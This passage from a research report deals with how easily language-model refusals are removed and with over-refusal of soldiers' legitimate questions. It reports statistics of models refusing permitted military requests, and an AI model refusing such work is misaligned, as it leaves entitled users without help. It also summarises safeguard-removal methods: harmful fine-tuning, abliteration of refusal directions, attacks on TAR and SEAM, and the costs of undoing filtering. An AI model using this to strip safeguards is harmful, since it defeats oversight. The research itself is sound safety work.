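| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

On its own, GPT-5.6 refused cyber requests about as often as GPT-5.5 did, and biology requests less often. Yet with its filters running, GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that FAR.AI could not defeat. This suggests that much of that generation's protection lay outside the weights. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks. OpenAI generated its prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the low scores exaggerate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would fail against ordinary attackers.

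Astra's refusals are part of the trained model, so its scores mean it is no longer accurate to say that a leading model's resistance to prompts comes almost entirely from filters. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity, since OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker. To check for this, the company took half of the test prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. The tests used only prompts, so they do not measure how much fine-tuning Astra's refusals would withstand.

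CAISI's results also suggest that training alone can provide some protection. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the models from local copies of the weights, which can only apply to the open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the American models' 8 percent is a simple average of four models, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, about a third of R1-0528's rate. Both were open-weight models facing a common jailbreak, so the difference probably comes from training. However, AISI found that its own experts got past the safeguards of open-weight models very quickly compared with those of well-defended closed ones.

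Anthropic could repair Claude Fable 5 after release because it is a hosted model. The company released it on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it shortly afterwards because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic addressed the problem and made the model available again worldwide on 1 July. By contrast, a working attack on an open-weight model remains usable indefinitely, as Struppek and colleagues note.

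### When an honest reason sounds like a pretext

A bomb-disposal officer may tell a model that they need to know how a device works to disarm it, but a bomb-maker can type the same words. A model that sees only the text cannot tell the two apart. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot suggests that many models still give the stated reason a lot of weight.

This is partly deliberate. Developers want their models to help genuine researchers, and a model that ignored context would be useless to many professionals. The pilot counts every compliant answer as a failure, which makes sense for a test of terrorist misuse. But a military customer might consider some of those answers correct, and might see over-refusals among the cases where a model still refused after the user gave a legitimate reason.

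Stricter training doesn't remove the conflict between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside group that tests biological safeguards, found that Astra with its safeguards running refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99 percent for Sol to 95.3 percent for Astra, according to OpenAI. Legitimate cyber defenders also have harmless requests refused.

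An operator can check who holds an account, which is better evidence than the wording of a prompt. OpenAI runs programmes that give vetted organisations and security professionals more help with sensitive biology and cyber work, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. A military network can go further because it already records each user's identity, unit and clearance. If permissions depend on the account, the bomb-disposal officer does not have to justify the request in the prompt. Someone with stolen credentials would still get the account's permissions, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

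The alternative is to train the model to accept a user's stated military purpose. That would be convenient on a device without a network connection, where no remote server can check the user's account. But anyone who captured the device could claim the same purpose and get the same answers without any fine-tuning.

Soldiers who learn that the model will answer if given a better-sounding reason will tend to supply one, whether or not it is true. Their commanders would then be relying on a refusal that users can get past by adding a sentence. On a monitored system, the logs would at least contain the first request, the refusal and the new explanation, and a supervisor could ask about it.

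## Why refusals are easier to undo than knowledge

A little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, yet the model usually keeps most of its general ability. Different researchers attribute this to where in a reply safety tuning takes effect, how the model represents a refusal internally, or how little safety data there is compared with pretraining data. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different ways of making refusals last.

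### Safety tuning acts mostly on the opening words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the prompt and the reply so far. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning changes these probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of a reply.

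They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For the token at position t, it is

D(t) = Σ p_tuned(w) × ln[p_tuned(w) / p_base(w)]

The sum is over every possible next token w. The two probabilities are the ones the safety-tuned model and the base model assign to w, given the same prompt and the same first t − 1 tokens of the reply. D(t) is measured in nats and is zero if the models agree exactly.

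Suppose that a base model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusing word 5 percent of the time, and that safety tuning raises this to 98 percent. If all other openings count as a single alternative, then

D(1) = 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.95) ≈ 2.84 nats

Now suppose the reply has already begun by complying. The base model continues the harmful answer with probability 0.90 and the tuned model with probability 0.88. The divergence at that token is only about 0.002 nats, so tuning has hardly changed what follows a compliant opening.

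Real models showed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues compared the token predictions of the tuned and base versions of a Llama 2 and a Gemma model, each with about 7 billion weights, over harmful answers to 330 requests. The predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Both tuned models began about 96 percent of their replies with the same few stock phrases. Such phrases greatly reduced harmful answers even without safety tuning. The base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its reply with an apology and a refusal. The base model had learned in pretraining that, in ordinary text, someone who begins by declining usually goes on to decline.

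Safety training does little to teach a model to refuse beyond the opening of a reply. People who write sample answers do not write half of a harmful reply and then refuse. When the developer scores the model's own replies, nearly all begin with a refusal, so the scoring rarely penalises harmful text that follows a compliant start.

This would explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the opening tokens changed most. When they repeated the full training with a penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause. The penalty also works as a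 safeguard for a developer's fine-tuning service or an army that tunes its own model, but a thief can train without it.

Another of the team's experiments shows that shallowness explains only part of why refusals are easy to undo. The team trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. When given the start of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 42 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the length of the start, while the retrained model did so less than 5 percent of the time. The retrained model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke its safety, though often less completely.

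Some of the 2024 evidence is dated. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), older models such as GPT-4o mostly give bare, formulaic refusals, while most newer ones give ethical reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92 percent of its refusals. But more varied refusals don't necessarily mean that safety tuning affects more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the effect of a standard tuning method still fades after the opening. Changing the order of the training made the effect 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models. If harmful fine-tuning removed refusals just as quickly from models with this deeper tuning, that would be strong evidence against the shallow-tuning account.

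### Refusal has a compact internal representation

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present. In 2024, a team led by Andy Arditi found that a single direction largely controlled whether a model refused.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that this finding was too simple. It reported sets of up to five directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and every mixture of the directions in a set also influenced refusal. Larger Qwen models supported more directions than smaller ones. The paper also identified independent directions, meaning that suppressing one left the strength of the others unchanged. Even so, five directions are very few compared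 with the 5,120 dimensions of the activations in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. A small change to a model can therefore remove much of its refusal behaviour and leave most other behaviour unchanged.

Several directions would make refusals more durable if each could sustain a refusal when the others failed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in many models they cannot, and that suppressing one feature is often enough to stop the model refusing. It proposes training models to have separate pathways to refusal, each able to work alone. The representation account predicts that such models will be harder to alter, so trying to alter them would test it. It would also count against the account if refusals were easy to remove from models in which they were spread as widely as general knowledge.

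Models decline some questions because they lack the answer and others for safety reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that both kinds of reply share a dominant direction and differ mainly in the final layers. A ministry that suppresses safety refusals might therefore get a model that is also less likely to admit it doesn't know something, which would matter to intelligence analysts.

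### Safety data is tiny beside pretraining data

Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to drift back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They trace it to the relative amounts of data used in pretraining and fine-tuning.

They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the weaker spring stretches further. In the same way, a small amount of new training should worsen the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

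size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same constant for every dataset

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, further training would disturb the model's fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

To test for drift, the researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and vice versa. Returning to an earlier version was easier in every comparison, as measured by training error, but the difference was sometimes very small. In the closest case, the errors were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

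A second test gave clearer results. The team trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. The models with the most safety training lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than those with less safety training. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

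The evidence for the drift account is the weakest of the three. The largest model in the second test had only 7 billion weights. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, and it treats the model as fitting all its datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. The account is consistent with the finding that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models, also warns that later training and distillation (training one model on another's output) may degrade safety. But training only for capability could damage refusals without any pull towards pretraining. The drift account makes the more specific prediction that new training on neutral text moves a model towards its base version's behaviour, and does so faster in larger models. Evidence that neutral training moved models in other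 directions just as often would count against it.

### Willingness and knowledge

According to all three accounts, safety tuning mainly changes a model's willingness (how likely it is to reproduce information on request) and leaves its knowledge (the information it can reproduce) in place.

The fine-tuning experiments support this distinction. The ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cannot have contained the answers to hundreds of other harmful requests, so most of that information must already have been in the model's weights.

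A model's ability to recognise harm also seems to outlast its refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a model writes a harmful reply, its internal signs of recognising the harm grow stronger, even though they don't show in the text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the training of OLMo 3 7B, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The model's representation of moral concepts formed during pretraining and survived later training with one adjustment, while the refusal mechanism came largely from post-training. Suppressing that mechanism cut the refusal rate on a set of test requests from 25 percent to zero, but scores for moral judgement barely differed (0.73 and 0.75). These results may not hold for every model, since the main experiment on what triggers refusals used only OLMo, and a Llama model's refusals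 appeared to draw on a broader range of moral content.

General knowledge survives too, at least as far as quizzes can measure it. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports that altering 24 open models to reduce their refusals lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice test by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that reason at length before answering can lose more. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that suppressing refusals in four such models typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent.

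For a defence ministry, the distinction means a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks dangerous information. Unless the developer kept that information out of the training data, anyone who obtains the weights also obtains the information.

### Reasoning models and very large models

Much of the early evidence comes from small models that answer immediately. Many current models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. They can check whether a request is harmful during that step, so their refusals might depend less on the first few words.

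For most requests, whether a model refuses still seems to be settled early. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models. Given a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, a simple classifier could predict with 76 to 88 percent accuracy whether the model would refuse. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Whenever allowing the models to reason reduced either harmful answers or over-refusal, it increased the other.

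Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute a larger role to the model's reasoning. In one model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, a small change in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has explicit safety training, the outcome was determined more gradually. Both teams tested gpt-oss-20b, but Yamaguchi and colleagues traced its reasoning only on requests where different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, while Ri and colleagues used thousands of requests, including many clear-cut ones. Reasoning may therefore matter mostly in borderline cases, which probably include many military questions.

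*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) found that poorly safety-tuned reasoning models detected harm throughout their reasoning, but their internal signal for refusal dropped sharply just before the answer. Better-tuned models, including ones from the Phi and Qwen3 families that Ri and colleagues also tested, showed little or no drop. Retraining on 1.7 percent of the usual safety data, selected by the size of this drop, improved safety about as much as using all of it. Refusals can therefore be easy to restore as well as to remove, as one would expect if the knowledge behind them is intact.

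The representation account needs further revision for reasoning models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in one 8-billion-weight model, the internal state and the written reasoning both sustained refusals, so interfering with only one often failed to stop them. This gives some protection, but someone who has the weights can interfere with both.

Hadetskyi and colleagues tested models with 0.6 billion to about a trillion weights. In the largest, refusal was spread widely across the layers. Changing a few layers, which had been enough in earlier models, no longer worked, but broader changes still removed many refusals. The effect depended more on the type of safety training and the model's design than on size. For example, two Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights responded very differently. These results don't support the idea that larger models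 lose their safety tuning faster, but they don't directly test drift because the team edited the weights instead of fine-tuning.

A few models hardly changed, but Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can remove those models' refusals. The team's exact refusal rates are uncertain because they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. When Yang and colleagues checked a similar method against 50 hand-labelled replies from their reasoning model, the method caught only 36 percent of the refusals.

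Hadetskyi and colleagues removed many of the cyber-security refusals from a model with about a trillion weights while largely preserving its refusals on several other subjects. A cyber command might want its own model to behave this way.

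## Tests of safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning takes little effort because the model's weights already contain the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have tried two main ways to make it harder. One is to train the model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails. The other is to leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals can get little dangerous information from it.

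### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). They considered attackers who have the model's weights and can run perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning, where each step updates the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples. They excluded attackers who use only jailbreaks and those who could spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, since the latter could train their own model.

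TAR starts from a model in which a conventional method has already suppressed the dangerous knowledge. In each round, the developer simulates a 64-step attack on the model and measures how far the attack succeeded. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while holding the model's behaviour on harmless text in place. As a formula, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

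a × average of R(attack(θ)) + b × H(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, R measures the attack's success, H measures the damage to ordinary performance, and a and b set the balance between R and H. The researchers ran 750 rounds of this for weapons-related knowledge.

The choice of R affected how long the model could disrupt an attack. When the team rewarded large errors in the attacked model's predictions, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. When they rewarded uncertain predictions instead, the disruption lasted for the whole attack.

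The team tested TAR on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security that stand in for weapons knowledge. Random guessing would score 25 percent. On the biology questions, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5 percent without a defence and 28.1 percent with TAR. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent. With four other methods of suppressing the knowledge, the score rose back to between 61 and 66 percent.

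The protection lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points. It was also much weaker for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, a model trained with a version of TAR designed to protect refusals complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

### Repeating the tests

Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. The paper tested only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were meant to resist. By then, TAR's developers claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after training on up to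 10,000 harmful examples.

Fine-tuning software normally shuffles the training examples into an order set by a number called the random seed. The original RepNoise test ran without shuffling, so every run gave the same result. The auditors turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. In two of the three original set-ups, the most successful run left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

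They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. In TAR's own evaluation, two of these had failed completely and the third had brought the biology score back to about 45 percent. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60 percent, close to that of the undefended model. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so the first team had reported accurately. But an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best model, so the best run is a better guide to durability than a typical one.

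Attacks also became more reliable when the auditors used a standard training program instead of the one written for the original paper, or slightly altered the training schedule. The auditors traced part of TAR's apparent strength to large, abrupt changes in the weights during the first few steps of fine-tuning. An attacker can avoid these changes by making smaller updates at the start. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to eliminate a similar weakness when they designed TAR.

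Even the format of the questions affected the scores. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25 percent on the biology questions in the standard format, no better than guessing. When the auditors put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45 percent. The developers released a version that fixed this problem, but it often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model, and it complied with more harmful requests on unrelated subjects.

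Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has held out for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools. Few claims about model safeguards have been that precise. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result they knew of from outside testers was resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

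### The 2026 benchmarks and simpler attacks

Two benchmarks published in 2026 are meant to make such claims comparable. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, automatically searching through 40 versions of each attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, and they graded the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

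Five of the 21 models had extra defences. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model's general knowledge score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The team then applied each of seven published defences, including TAR, to three models. None of the resulting models both withstood the full set of attacks and remained useful. Most of the work used models with at most 8 billion weights, but a 70-billion-weight Llama model did no better in a preliminary test.

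Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful examples. After the researchers tuned it for this attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. An army that fine-tunes a model on its own records, a few of which happen to be harmful, faces a risk closer to this weak attack than to an attack by a determined enemy. A defence that fails against such an enemy could therefore still be useful to the army.

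The other benchmark, *TamperTest*, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score. Tests run only at the start and end cannot distinguish a safeguard that fails immediately from one that holds for most of the attack.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model to get past these safeguards. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a second defence, SEAM, which is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. They used two well-known methods that take few resources and no fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

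TAR held up better than SEAM. On one set of requests, the two attack methods together succeeded 28 percent of the time against an 8-billion-weight Llama model with TAR and 73 percent against the same model with SEAM. But TAR again reduced the model's general knowledge score, from 68 percent to 47.4 percent. The attack success rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variants worked.

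Kuo and colleagues proposed extra training against one of the two methods. This helped, but even when combined with TAR, it left the Llama model complying with 43 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 67 percent after the simpler attack. They conclude that a defence that makes refusals harder to remove but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model will remain open to attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a definition of tamper resistance, since people who run their own models can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

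### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If a safeguard fails because the model still has dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They drew up a list of specialist terms and searched the pretraining documents for them. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4 percent of the total. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which decided which ones to keep.

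The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on WMDP's biology questions and about as well on general knowledge. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

To test durability, the team fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best competing safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing method.

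Filtering probably withstands fine-tuning because the attacker must find documents that teach the model what was filtered out. This would also explain why filtering works poorly for general tendencies, since a model needs no rare facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to corrupt. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics, and that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

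Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge this explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rescaled some of the *Deep Ignorance* models' weights in a way that leaves every answer unchanged, then fine-tuned the original and rescaled models for 293 steps on biology questions. Rescaling raised the filtered model's final score on the training questions from 58.5 to 69.3 percent, close to the 68.9 percent that the unfiltered model reached without rescaling. The team could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, though nobody had removed anything from its training data.

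They argue mathematically that the information in a model does not determine how fast it learns, and they construct an artificial model that contains no information about the right answers yet learns them in a single step. This is a strong objection to treating filtering as a guarantee, but weaker evidence that filtering achieves nothing, because the experiment was far shorter than the original and used three runs per model. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered model 60 percent. Rescaling had reduced the gap from about 15 points to six, which is small enough to be chance.

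Filtering has also proved cheap to reverse in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, which cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

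### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A search tool could supply the same text. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

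It is unclear how much such a model would help with a real project. Experts search for information in their own field better than novices, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has compared large models with and without knowledge of a field on complex tasks when both can use a search tool.

A military customer may want the material that the filter removes. A unit that defends against chemical and biological weapons needs a model that understands them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive cyber security. Filters also remove harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of what it removed was on target. Some of the rest might be useful to an army doctor. *Shaping capabilities with token-level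 data filtering* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document.

Supplying knowledge in the prompt can help an enemy get around filtering, but it could also be useful to the model's owner. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the operator of a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. A ministry could do something similar by putting a filtered model on field devices and keeping the sensitive documents on a guarded server. Anyone who captured a device would get a model without the sensitive knowledge, but soldiers would also lose access to that knowledge if their connection to the server failed.

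A developer can also confine the dangerous knowledge to a known part of the weights during pretraining and delete that part before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes such a method, which tolerates some mislabelled documents. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer then has two models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the dangerous knowledge. The complete model is no better protected against theft than an ordinary one.

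*DETER* (2026), published in November, goes beyond filtering. It uses the dangerous documents during pretraining to suppress the subject repeatedly, and aims to make that subject harder to teach the model later. Any such gain would also make it harder for a customer to teach the model that subject.

### What a state could spend

The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* was long by the standards of the field, but its 305 million tokens are only about 0.055 percent of the 550 billion on which the models were trained. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars, at 5 dollars per GPU-hour, and they treat 10,000 steps as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the lost knowledge. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about 200 dollars.

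O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is not an obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and producing truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

Nobody has published the cost of undoing filtering in a model with a trillion weights, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. The computing needed for training grows approximately in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so

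cost of computing ≈ 50 dollars × (weights ÷ 6.9 billion) × (tokens ÷ 305 million)

The right-hand column below assumes that the larger model needs 100 times as many tokens and that the data costs ten times as much.

| | Filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* | Hypothetical larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9 billion | 1 trillion |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million | 30.5 billion |
| Computing | about $50 | about $725,000 |
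| Data | about $200,000 | about $2 million |
| Total | about $200,000 | about $2.7 million |

These assumptions are meant to be unfavourable to the attacker. In the protein models, a 20-fold increase in size raised the computing needed for recovery about 30- to 80-fold. In the table, a 145-fold increase in size raises it 14,500-fold. Even so, the total cost is only around 1 percent of the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading system. A defence ministry could still pay it if the true figure were ten times higher.

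The data may cost a state less than the table suggests. A government with its own weapons laboratories probably has better documents than it could commission, though it also has less need for a model to explain them. Filtering is a more serious obstacle for a small group that has the weights but lacks both the documents and the experts to assemble them.

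## Tests on military questions and simulated crises

Most tests of safety tuning count it as a failure when a model answers a question about explosives, but when a soldier has a lawful reason to ask, refusing is the failure. Several teams have measured how often models refuse legitimate military requests, and one has measured the downsides of stopping those refusals. Other researchers have put models in charge of countries in simulated crises. Models rarely refuse anything in these simulations, so the studies measure how cautiously they act.

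### Refusals of soldiers' questions

EdgeRunner AI, the start-up that worked with the US Army on a fine-tuned model, published the most direct test in March 2026. The company sells military models, so it benefits if general-purpose models appear to refuse too much. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The main writer had spent 20 years in the special forces. The veterans aimed for questions that soldiers often ask but that a model would probably refuse. Because the questions were chosen to be likely to draw refusals, the results cannot show how often a soldier would meet one in normal work, and are more useful for comparing models.

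The team sorted the replies in two steps. A program first searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I can't". Replies with none of these phrases counted as answers, whether or not they were correct. A second language model then judged whether each remaining reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. The team had tried using only the second model, but the questions triggered its own safety training, and it marked many full answers as refusals.

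The team tested 31 public models and three military ones. The table gives a selection. Where a row does not add up to 100, most of the remaining replies were blank, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked them.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
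| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 0.3% | 96.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before replying, so a buyer who tested it in one mode and used it in the other would misjudge how often it refuses. The absolute rates also depend on the wording of the questions. When the team had language models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, the ranking of the models stayed much the same, but DeepSeek R1 refused only 8.9 percent and GPT-5.2 refused 80.5 percent.

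EdgeRunner made its 20B model by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b for military use, and the refusal rate hardly changed, even though ordinary fine-tuning often weakens safety tuning by accident. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built on a model from the French developer Mistral, answered far more questions. The paper gives no score for the original Mistral model, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from that model or from EdgeRunner's training.

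### What removing the refusals cost

FitzGerald and colleagues then edited the weights of EdgeRunner 20B to suppress the internal direction that controls refusal, a procedure called abliteration. They made versions ranging from lightly to heavily edited and tested each on the veterans' questions, ten sets of military tasks and seven general tests. The losses below are relative to the unedited model's scores, so a loss of 2 percent would turn a score of 80 into 78.4.

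| Veterans' questions answered | Average loss on military tasks | Average loss on general tests | Loss on a test of popular misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | – | – | – |
| 69.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| 79.6% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| 88.2% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| 93.1% | 14.3% | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| 82.7% (heaviest edit) | 34.2% | 10.3% | 21.8% |

Removing the first two-thirds of the refusals did little harm to the model's test performance, but removing the rest did more. When the model was edited beyond the version that answered 93.1 percent, its average losses on both kinds of test grew, and it also answered fewer of the veterans' questions.

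Losses varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. In the version that answered 93.1 percent, scores fell by 28 percent on personnel questions and 24 percent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft, but only 4 percent on cyber questions. The last column of the table may matter more. Even the version with the small average loss did noticeably worse on a test of whether a model repeats common false beliefs, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to use that version for analysis.

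These losses were measured for only one method on one model. Lermen and colleagues used fine-tuning to cut a Llama 2 model's refusal rate to below 1 percent with no measurable loss of ability, though they used fewer and easier tests. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that editing is a stopgap and that the lasting solution is to design a military model from the ground up, which is the kind of work their company does. They keep their military test sets private for security reasons, but members of the US armed forces and civil servants can ask to audit them.

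### Questions about the law of war

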